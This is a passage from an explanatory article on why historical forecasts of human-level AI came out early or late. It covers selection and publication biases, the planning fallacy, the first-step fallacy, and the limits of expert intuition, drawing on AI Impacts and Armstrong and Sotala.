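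This defence weakens as the wait grows. With a 3.4% yearly chance, an event would take eighty years or more only about one time in sixteen. A forecaster who started out unsure of the yearly chance should lower their estimate of it after decades without success, and so predict a longer wait, unless progress in the field gave a reason to raise it again.

By 2012, fifteen of the predictions had passed their dates and failed. The gaps between when they were made and the dates they gave were spread much like those in the whole collection. From this similarity, Armstrong and Sotala also inferred that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors.

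AI Impacts rejects the inference because short forecasts fail sooner than long ones, so the failed forecasts are not a fair sample of the old ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people said "ten years", ten said "twenty" and ten said "thirty". By the end of 2010, all thirty of the ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only twenty of the twenty-year forecasts and ten of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts would be shorter on average than the full set, even though people made the same forecasts each time.

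The whole collection would match the failed forecasts only if the people forecasting in 2010 differed sharply from their predecessors, for example if sixty said "ten years", thirty said "twenty" and nobody said "thirty". So the match that Armstrong and Sotala found suggests, if anything, that old and new forecasts came from different distributions. The direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence that they are alike, and AI Impacts accepts that this similarity counts somewhat against the newer forecasts.

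One popular explanation for why predictions cluster twenty years ahead is that this is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that nobody will check during the forecaster's career. AI Impacts thought the evidence for this was weak and found little evidence that any bias had caused the cluster.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed a version of this idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau.

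Maes noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public forecasts of when this would be possible and plotted them against the year in which each forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data. Kelly searched for forecasts of the "singularity" that superhuman AI would bring and found a much weaker pattern. About half the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, even on the generous assumption that they would live to 100.

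Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) named a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, in either direction. The earlier count in Armstrong's blog post was 6 of 37 (16%). AI Impacts also tested the idea by comparing forecasters' ages with how many years away they predicted AI to be. If people aimed for the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old might say "fifty years" and a seventy-year-old "ten", which would produce a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, or practically none.

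This is good evidence against the strict version of the law, in which forecasts bunch around the forecaster's death. Kelly's wording was looser and required only that most favourable predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The data don't refute this looser version, but it explains very little, because a forty-year-old who says "twenty years" for any reason will satisfy it. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests the strict version could still be true of forecasts about copying minds into computers, since that might save the forecaster's life directly.

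### Platt's law

A similar saying, called Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt, is that AI is always thirty years away. In 1993 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and acknowledged Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty. To avoid the same vagueness, he added in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

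Platt's law became better known in 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used it to mock a 2020 forecast for 2052. The blogger Scott Alexander examined the law in a 2022 essay, *Biological Anchors*, and found that well-known forecasts often missed the thirty-year mark. Moravec's 1988 forecast and one of Kurzweil's from 2001 were both for twenty-two years ahead. Alexander counted Vinge's as exactly thirty, but Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn Vinge's range into 2017, twenty-four years ahead. The same forecast can therefore support either Platt's law or the cluster at twenty years.

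Matthew Barnett, another researcher, tested the law on the AI Impacts data. A line drawn thirty years ahead of each forecast seemed to fit well by eye, but Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, objected that people tend to ignore outliers when they judge a fit that way. Barnett then fitted a regression line to all the data, and it matched the law poorly. The fit improved when he left out forecasts for dates beyond 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then twenty-five years ahead. Alexander was undecided. He thought it roughly true that forecast dates had moved later by about a year per year between 1960 and the 2020s, but not obviously true after 1980.

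More recent forecasts have not stayed a constant distance ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. With a constant distance, it would have moved one year later. The distance fell from 38 years to 24, and in the survey of December 2024 it was 18. Researchers' median forecast now falls fifteen to twenty-five years ahead because they brought their dates forward. Platt's law would give a date of 2056 for a forecast made in 2026, whereas *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the range under discussion that year at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

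## How the record is filtered: who forecasts, what is published and what has come due

The collection of 95 predictions contains only forecasts that someone chose to make, that were published, and that two searchers later found. Forecasts with early dates may be more likely to pass each of these steps. They also stand out when anyone checks the record, because only forecasts that were too early can be marked wrong until human-level AI arrives. These are all forms of selection bias, in which the forecasts we see are not a fair sample of all forecasts, so the record can look optimistic even if forecasters in general are not.

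### Optimists join the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from a simple model in which the date a person expects depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism and understanding of the history of technology. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to make a career in AI, so people in the field will tend to name earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they learned the same facts. The same sorting happens within the field, because researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly.

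Suppose that everyone knew what AI researchers know, and that the dates they expected then followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 25 years. If only people with earlier-than-average dates enter the field, the mean date in the field is

2060 − 25 × √(2/π) ≈ 2060 − 20 = 2040.

In this example, the field's average forecast is twenty years earlier than the average among equally informed people in general, even though nobody reasons badly or changes their mind after joining. The standard deviation also shrinks from 25 years to about 15, so researchers would agree with one another more than the facts justify.

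People choose careers for many reasons besides their beliefs about dates. If people with early dates were only twice as likely to join the field as people with late ones, two thirds of the field would average 2040 and one third 2080, for an overall mean of about 2053, or seven years early. A bias of twenty years therefore requires very strong sorting.

AI Impacts looked for such an effect by dividing the edited version of the collection into groups. The medians below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and use its reading of each statement, not Armstrong's.

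| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by eighteen years, which AI Impacts rounds to two decades. The gap is only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups, but at least sixty between the least optimistic. This is roughly what one would expect if people who expect very late dates stayed out of AGI research.

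AI Impacts treats the gap as an upper limit on the bias, because several other factors could have widened it and few could have narrowed it. How much of the gap counts as bias in the AGI group depends on the group's size. If a group makes up a share *p* of all researchers and its average forecast is *G* years earlier than everyone else's, its average is (1 − *p*) × *G* years earlier than that of all researchers combined. With an eighteen-year gap, the AGI researchers' average would be about 16 years earlier than the whole field's if they were a tenth of the field, and 9 years earlier if they were half of it.

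Sorting people into groups distorts the record when some groups are overrepresented, as AGI researchers are. They are a small part of the field but made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000. AI researchers of all kinds made 29. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers in particular.

### Optimism or expertise

AGI researchers may also expect earlier dates because they know more about the subject. In that case, correcting for the gap would make a forecast worse. AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out. Its argument also applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, because an explicit calculation that others can check leaves less room for a forecaster's temperament.

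Newer evidence gives the expertise explanation some support. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the public and superforecasters its question about eight-hour software tasks. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts' 2030, as selection would lead us to expect. But superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028. They built their reputations by forecasting other subjects rather than by choosing a career in AI, so enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain their answer.

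The wider field's forecasts have also moved toward those of the AGI researchers. The field's median in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was 2042, halfway between the 2051 and 2033 in the table, though the survey measured the date differently. The shift probably was not caused by an influx of optimistic newcomers, because most of it came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is very little time for a field's membership to change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that researchers from the two conferences covered in both years held views very similar to those of the full 2023 sample. Enthusiasm can still spread through a field without good reason, and neither the 2033 nor the 2042 forecast can be checked yet.

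A more direct test compares the forecasts of people who expect human-level AI soon with those of other people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and other outcomes for 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result therefore favours neither the view that the first group has special knowledge, which should have raised its scores, nor the view that it is too optimistic, which should have lowered them. The questions also looked only a year ahead, so the survey is a weak test of long-range judgement.

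The same survey suggests how much self-selection can matter. AI Digest, which ran it, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030. AI Impacts, which invited researchers individually and used the same definition at about the same time, got a median of 2042. Self-selection doesn't explain all of the twelve-year gap, because the volunteers were mostly junior and the analysts combined the two sets of answers differently.

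There is even weaker evidence that AI researchers as a whole are biased compared with people outside the field. The fifty-year gap in the table depends on six statements from "others". A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found that computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views, though AI Impacts had not examined that result in detail.

### Early dates are easier to publish

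Even among people with the same training, those who expect AI soon may be more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to state views that they think others do not share, and a book about the future has to interest its readers. Both reasons could favour very late dates as well as very early ones. Concern about the consequences favours early dates more clearly, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more pressing reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers probably find the more urgent warning more attractive too.

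The way collectors record forecasts can add to the effect. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor publicly bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil but recorded nothing for Kapor, although both had taken a position on the same date. In another case, a group seems to have been asked whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never. The collection recorded each "within seventy years" as a forecast of seventy years and ignored the other answers. Some of those people may have expected AI in twenty years, so this mistake could make a forecast look too late as well as too early. AI Impacts says it has tried to remove such entries.

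Some negative forecasts are never published. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the twenty-first century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will describe a world without it and may not add that they expect it later. If the ten expected dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, their average is 2050. Only the five dates from 2005 to 2045 appear in the books, and they average 2025, so a reader who collects them will get an average twenty-five years earlier than that of all ten writers.

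In practice, some late dates get published. If early dates in this example were only twice as likely to appear as late ones, the average published date would be about 2042, eight years too early.

To measure the effect of this filtering, AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups of people. Surveys should be filtered much less, because most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions, usually answer anonymously, and don't need to have anything surprising to say. Dates in the surveys were between zero and two decades later than those in the statements. AI Impacts put the effect on the median date at less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate", but did not control for most of the other differences between surveys and statements.

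Armstrong and Sotala had also found that surveys gave later dates than individual statements did, but their survey data all came from the poll that Michie published in 1973, while most of their statements were from recent decades. AI Impacts considers the circumstances too different for that comparison to be very informative. If anything, the earliest statements were more optimistic than later ones, so comparing the poll with statements from the same period would have shown a larger gap, though there were very few such statements.

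Because AI Impacts compared similar groups, optimists joining the field should affect the surveys and the statements about equally. Its estimate is therefore separate from the eighteen-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and the two can be added. A typical public statement by an AGI researcher might be early by as much as 18 + 10 = 28 years compared with a survey of other AI researchers. This is close to an upper limit, because it attributes the whole gap between the groups to bias.

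These estimates date from 2015, and the publication effect may have weakened since. A forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s was surprising then, but by early 2026 leaders of some of the main AI companies were naming dates one to four years away, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A prediction of 2080 from a well-known researcher may now be unusual.

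### Only early errors can come due

Suppose now that every forecast gets published and forecasters have no bias. Ten people each predict a different year for an event: 2015, 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2065. It happens in 2040, so five dates are too early and five too late, and their average is exactly right. The table shows what someone checking the record would know at different times.

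| Checked in | Known to be too early | Known to be too late | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2036 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2041 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

By 2026 three forecasts have come due, and all three have failed. They will turn out to be twenty years too early on average. By 2036 the record looks even worse, with five failures out of five. The forecasts that were too late, including the one for 2065, all prove wrong at the same time, when the event happens.

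Until an event happens, every forecast of it that has come due will have been too early, however skilled the forecasters. On the usual view, human-level AI has not yet arrived, so the failure of all the forecasts that have come due so far is not by itself evidence of bias.

The share of *all* forecasts that have failed is more informative, because it includes the open ones. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, all 37 answers of fifty years or less have failed, but the other 26 (41% of the total) are still open. Hardly any of the famous public forecasts from the same era are still open, so their record looks bad even by this measure.

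### Scoring forecasts that are still open

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would lead the researchers to underestimate how long people survive. They use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, to keep these patients in the data and count each one as having lived at least until the trial ended.

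An open forecast can be scored in the same way if the forecaster gave probabilities. The scorer finds the probability that the forecast assigned to "not by now". A common score is the logarithm of that probability:

- If the event has not happened, the score is ln(probability given to "not by now").
- If the event has happened, the score is ln(probability given to the year in which it happened).

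The best possible score is zero, and a forecast scores lower when it gave the outcome a lower probability. I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" scores very badly. If "± 10" meant one standard deviation of a normal distribution, 2026 is 3.2 standard deviations after the central date, and Good gave only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a wait this long, which gives a score of about −7.3.

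The people Müller and Bostrom surveyed at an AGI conference in 2012 and 2013 did far better. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. A straight line between these gives about a 19% chance by 2026, which leaves 81% for "not by now" and a score of −0.2. These respondents came from the group that should be most strongly selected for optimism, yet the outcome so far should not have surprised them much.

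Other surveys from that time gave similar results. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that AI Impacts has kept updating, shows that in every survey before 2016 the median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI fell in the 2020s. The median dates for a 50% chance, from twelve surveys of various years, ran from 2035 to 2074. Even a group with the earliest dates in these ranges, 2020 for a 10% chance and 2035 for a 50% chance, would have put the probability of no human-level AI by 2026 at about 74%.

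For the AI Impacts surveys, the curves that Adamczewski and others fit to the answers give a probability for any year, so no straight line is needed. The choice of curve has only a small effect on the combined result. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which implies a chance of roughly 90% or more that it would not arrive by 2026. Being right about that shows little skill, since the forecast was only three years old. Scores are comparable only between forecasts that have been open for the same length of time.

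This method cannot show that a forecast is too late, because later dates always score better while the event has not happened. Someone who says that human-level AI will never arrive gives 100% to "not by now" and gets a perfect score every year until it arrives. The method can show whether the wait so far should have surprised the forecaster, which separates Good's 1970 forecast from the surveys of the 2010s. Most forecasts from before 1990 gave no probabilities, so even this requires guesswork for them.

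### Milestones and the opposite filter

Milestones are more useful because many have already happened, so a forecast can turn out too late as well as too early. For example, the predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI scored missed in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and milestones are the quickest way to get more resolved forecasts.

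They can also mislead in the opposite direction if the scorer looks only at what AI has achieved. Suppose forecasters predict 2030 for each of ten milestones, which then arrive in 2021, 2023, 2025 and so on to 2039. The average arrival date is 2030, so the forecasts have no bias. But someone who lists the milestones reached by 2026 will find three, all early, by an average of seven years, and would conclude that forecasters are too pessimistic. An article about AI beating expectations is quite likely to draw on such a list.

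To avoid both problems, a scorer should list all the milestones in advance, fix a date for checking, and include those not yet reached in the score. If a forecaster gave each of twenty milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, about ten should have arrived by then. The forecasts were probably too early if only four have arrived, and too late if sixteen have. One technical advance can bring several milestones at once, so twenty milestones provide less evidence than twenty unrelated events would.

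### What gets through to the surveys

A survey avoids most of the publication effect, but not the selection of optimists into the field, because it goes to people already working there. Most of those invited also do not reply. The response rate for the AI Impacts survey was 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in December 2024. If people who forecast early dates were much more likely to reply, the published median would be too early.

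The organisers tried to prevent this self-selection. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so few were enthusiasts for the subject.

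The imbalances the organisers found seem, if anything, to make the survey's dates later than a representative sample would give. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. Portfolio reports that the organisers also think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. If these researchers share the views of their companies' leaders, including more of them would make the median date earlier. It is uncertain whether the median would then be more accurate, since these researchers may be both the best informed people in the field and the most strongly selected for optimism.

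The wording of the questions probably matters more than any of these imbalances. In 2023, respondents asked to give a year for a fixed probability put a 50% chance of HLMI seventeen years away, while those asked to give a probability for a fixed year put it thirty-four years away. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the second form of question also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. This seventeen-year difference is about as large as the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and nobody knows which form is more accurate.

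### How much bias is left

In its general review of AI predictions, last updated in 2020, AI Impacts said the only plausible substantial biases it knew of were the tendencies for optimists to become experts and for early dates to get published. Simon's 1960 forecast and Good's 1959 forecast were both for about twenty years ahead, while the median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years. Together, the two biases could account for up to 28 of the 30 years between them. The estimates of the biases' sizes come from forecasts made half a century later, so the close match may be a coincidence, but biases of about this size would explain most of the difference between the famous forecasters and their colleagues.

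The 1972 poll's median date, 2022, had passed by only four years in 2026, which is not yet a sign of bias. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the poll will have been twenty years too early. Selection could account for some of that error, because everyone polled worked in machine intelligence or close to it.

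## Errors of reasoning and incentive that bring dates forward

Selection can explain why the forecasts people remember are earlier than those most researchers would have given, but not why Simon and Good expected machines to match people within about twenty years. Critics have proposed several causes, some of them mistakes in reasoning and others career or financial incentives. The evidence for most of them comes from experiments on everyday tasks, the history of AI, or arithmetic. Researchers have checked only two causes, a lack of forecasting skill and the wish for a safe career, against collections of AI forecasts, and both checks were largely inconclusive.

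### The planning fallacy

People who estimate how long their own work will take tend to picture themselves doing it and add up the steps. They usually leave out interruptions and mistakes, so the estimate is too short. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. People make the error even when they know that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the fallacy on university students in five studies. In the first, 37 students in Canada who had nearly finished an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times the 33.9 days they had predicted. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by then.

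The students seem to have believed their predictions. In the second study, they were on average 74% sure that they would finish an academic project by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then. In the third, students thought aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, and only 3% were about possible problems. Another 7% were about their earlier projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

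The fourth study tested ways to correct the error. Students had one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those given no help predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Students who first recalled how close to a deadline they usually finished did little better, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. The bias disappeared only in a third group, who also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern and described how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for the students given no help, because some predicted too early a finish and others too late.

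People's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take is well established. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* found it, and *Backward planning*, a later study, lists similar findings for personal, academic and work-related tasks. But a forecast of human-level AI is mostly about other people's work. In the fifth study of *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler and colleagues asked a new set of students to predict when individual students from the fourth study would finish. These observers' predictions were too late on average, at 8.5 days against an actual 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other student's record, whereas only 2% of the students doing the exercise had mentioned their own.

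Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, was in much the same position as a student with a thesis. A researcher who answers a survey about the whole field is closer to an observer. This difference could help explain why AGI researchers gave dates eighteen years earlier than other AI researchers, but so could the tendency of optimists to choose AGI research. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

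The effect is also too small to account for the worst misses. The stretch factors in the first four studies ran from about 1.2 to 1.8 where nobody tried to correct the error. At 1.8, Simon's twenty-year forecast from 1960 would have come true in 1996, but it still had not thirty years later. Unlike a student writing a thesis, forecasters in 1960 did not know even roughly what steps remained before human-level AI.

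### The first-step fallacy

Early AI researchers had some successes to reason from. By 1957 programs could prove theorems and play checkers, and Simon told his audience that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems that people had tackled. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating success on a simple version of a problem as the first step on a continuous path to the full version. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose critique appeared in 1965, made the same criticism for decades. He compared the inference to climbing a hill and concluding that one will eventually reach the sky. A reviewer of Dreyfus's work agreed in The New York Review of Books that small early successes had led to overconfidence.

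A method that works on a small problem can fail on a larger one because the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. A program with thirty choices at every step must consider 900 sequences to look two steps ahead, and about 590 trillion to look ten steps ahead. The 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for defeating people who tried to move from small problems to larger ones. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found the AI laboratory at MIT growing explosively in 1974, but when he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that".

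Chess is the clearest test of the inference. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser cites, young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour. If they had been right, human-level AI should have followed soon after Deep Blue's win in 1997. By most accounts, it had still not arrived by 2026.

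Dreyfus did not impress researchers at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) made fun of an argument that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he decided that it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. A reader who took the wording literally would have expected far too little of later machines.

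The charge of first-step fallacy is hard to apply because some first steps do lead to the next. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed forty-five days later. Anyone who had dismissed the October result as only a first step would have been badly wrong. Dreyfus himself still maintained in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was making progress toward its goal, or even that the goal was possible. The first-step fallacy explains the errors of the 1960s well, but as a standing rule it would push every forecast later regardless of the evidence.

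### Several requirements and several routes

Forecasters can also judge each obstacle sensibly but combine the judgements badly. Muehlhauser (2016), in a companion study of AI timelines, describes people who list what current systems lack, such as long-term memory or the ability to plan at several levels, and then guess how long it will take to supply the missing pieces. Suppose human-level AI needs five such pieces, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. If the five are independent, the chance of having them all by then is only (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so a forecast of twenty years for human-level AI would be too early.

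To find the correct median, suppose that each advance is equally likely to arrive in any year until it does. Waits of this kind follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The chance that a given advance has arrived after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/20), and the chance that all *n* have arrived is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting the result to 50% and solving for *t* gives

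*t* = −20 × log₂(1 − 2^(−1/*n*)).

When five advances are all required, the median wait is about 59 years. If any one of *n* advances would be enough, the chance that none has arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*nt*/20), and the median wait is 20/*n* years.

| Number of advances | Median wait if all are needed (years) | Median wait if any one is enough (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 |
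| 3 | 46 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 59 | 4 |
| 10 | 78 | 2 |

Forecasters will predict too early a date if they overlook a necessary advance, and too late a date if they overlook an alternative route. Both mistakes are easy to make, because people cannot list advances they haven't thought of. Writing in 1963, Claude Shannon was more worried about overlooking alternative routes, and remarked that people who prophesy from past trends predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

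Having several possible routes to human-level AI can partly offset the delay from needing several advances. If there are three separate routes and each needs five advances of its own, the median wait is about 38 years, still nearly twice the forecast of twenty.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the advances are independent. If researchers must finish each advance before starting the next, five advances have a median wait of about 135 years. If a single discovery would supply all five, the median goes back to twenty years. There is some reason to take the last possibility seriously, since large language models turned out to be useful for many tasks that researchers had once treated as separate problems.

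This arithmetic shows how large the mistake would be, but not that forecasters made it. Most of the old forecasts don't list any requirements, so there is nothing to multiply. Muehlhauser notes that almost no forecaster of HLMI explains their reasoning in enough detail for someone else to find the point of disagreement. In conversation, he sometimes changed people's minds about one part of their argument, but their overall dates rarely moved. He suspects that their dates hadn't come from the parts they discussed, and says the same may be true of his own forecasts.

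### Hardware, grind and insight

Forecasters can avoid listing the requirements for AI by predicting that it will arrive when computer power matches the human brain, as Moravec did in 1988. Armstrong and Sotala call this type of forecast "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, and "insight", which is progress that needs a new and unexpected idea. People can often predict grind fairly well, provided they are not running the project themselves. Release dates for video games, for example, tend to be too early but are seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major problem. A forecast based on hardware assumes that AI requires only grind.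 It is valid only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

John McCarthy thought that AI needed both insight and large-scale engineering. In 1977 he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and estimated five to 500 years. One would expect such a wide range from someone who believed that the remaining work was mostly insight.

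In his study of timelines, Muehlhauser gives very little weight to hardware forecasts. Computers had probably had the power of a honeybee's brain for a long time, but engineers still did not know how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors as a bee does. Some forecasters add years for the difficulty of software, but in every case he had seen, the number was a guess. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by many orders of magnitude. If computer power doubles every two years, a thousandfold difference between estimates, which is about ten doublings, moves the date by about twenty years. In 2015, one method implied that computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the key date between 2042 and 2087.

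A hardware forecast that assumes no new insight is needed will be too early if one is needed and comes slowly. Other errors make forecasts too late. With good algorithms, a machine may need less computing power than a brain, and the most elaborate forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 compute model, gave dates that were too late.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of an insight whose arrival nobody could predict. They thought its age hinted that it was probably not about to be solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that two independent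 groups confirmed it the next day.

The proof supports the claim that insights are hard to date, though it came earlier than expected. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. A single insight may be unpredictable, but the average rate over many problems is fairly steady, so a forecaster in 2012 could still have given a sensible probability by looking at other conjectures. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the time to a proof was roughly exponentially distributed, with a median of about 100 years. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) also found a good exponential fit, with a rate of 1% a year, which implies a median of 69 years. At these rates, a problem that was open in 2012 would have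 a 9% to 13% chance of being solved by late 2026.

But the average rate can also change. According to Hindustan Times, people using AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and November 2026, far more than expected from any steady past rate.

These results also blur the line between grind and insight. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao was "pretty sure" a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Yet when researchers analyzed the quasi-Riemann proof, Keating saw many ideas that people had already toyed with but never managed to combine. If a computer can search through combinations of ideas like these, some of what looked like insight is grind, and more computing power will speed it up. A forecast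 based on hardware would then be more reasonable than it was in 1988, provided the ability extends beyond mathematics and programming, which Understanding AI regards as an open question.

### Judgement without feedback

A forecaster without an explicit model has to rely on intuition, and psychologists know a fair amount about when expert intuition works. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how competent experts are because they had studied different kinds of work. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts were skilled, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience.

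Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to explain the difference. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of people such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had studied errors, so they expected to disagree. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen next.
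- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

People can feel confident in judgments that have little predictive value. As a young man, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted.

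Forecasts made twenty years ahead fail the second condition, practice with feedback, almost by definition. A researcher who makes one at thirty learns the result at fifty, and can test only one more by seventy. Even that overstates the practice available, since every forecast of human-level AI concerns the same event. The first condition, an environment regular enough to predict, is doubtful too. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts, in which experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that such events are too complex to predict. Technology may be more regular than politics, as the long run of Moore's law suggests, but a steady trend in chips doesn't establish one in intelligence.

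AI researchers can be excellent judges of whether an experiment is likely to work, even if they are poor at predicting dates decades away. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. A researcher who is right about experiments every week may mistakenly feel equally sure about a date twenty years away.

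A lack of skill should scatter forecasts in both directions, so missing feedback alone does not explain why they are early. Missing feedback can, however, let an early bias from another source, such as the planning fallacy, go uncorrected for decades. This may be why Good moved his date by only fifteen years between 1959 and 1970, when no forecast of a "really useful" brain had yet come due.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts cannot show whether AI experts lack this skill, because of the spreadsheet error that Grace found. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models were better than their judgement, but it examined only five well-known cases, including the Dreyfus critique.

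### Careers and funding

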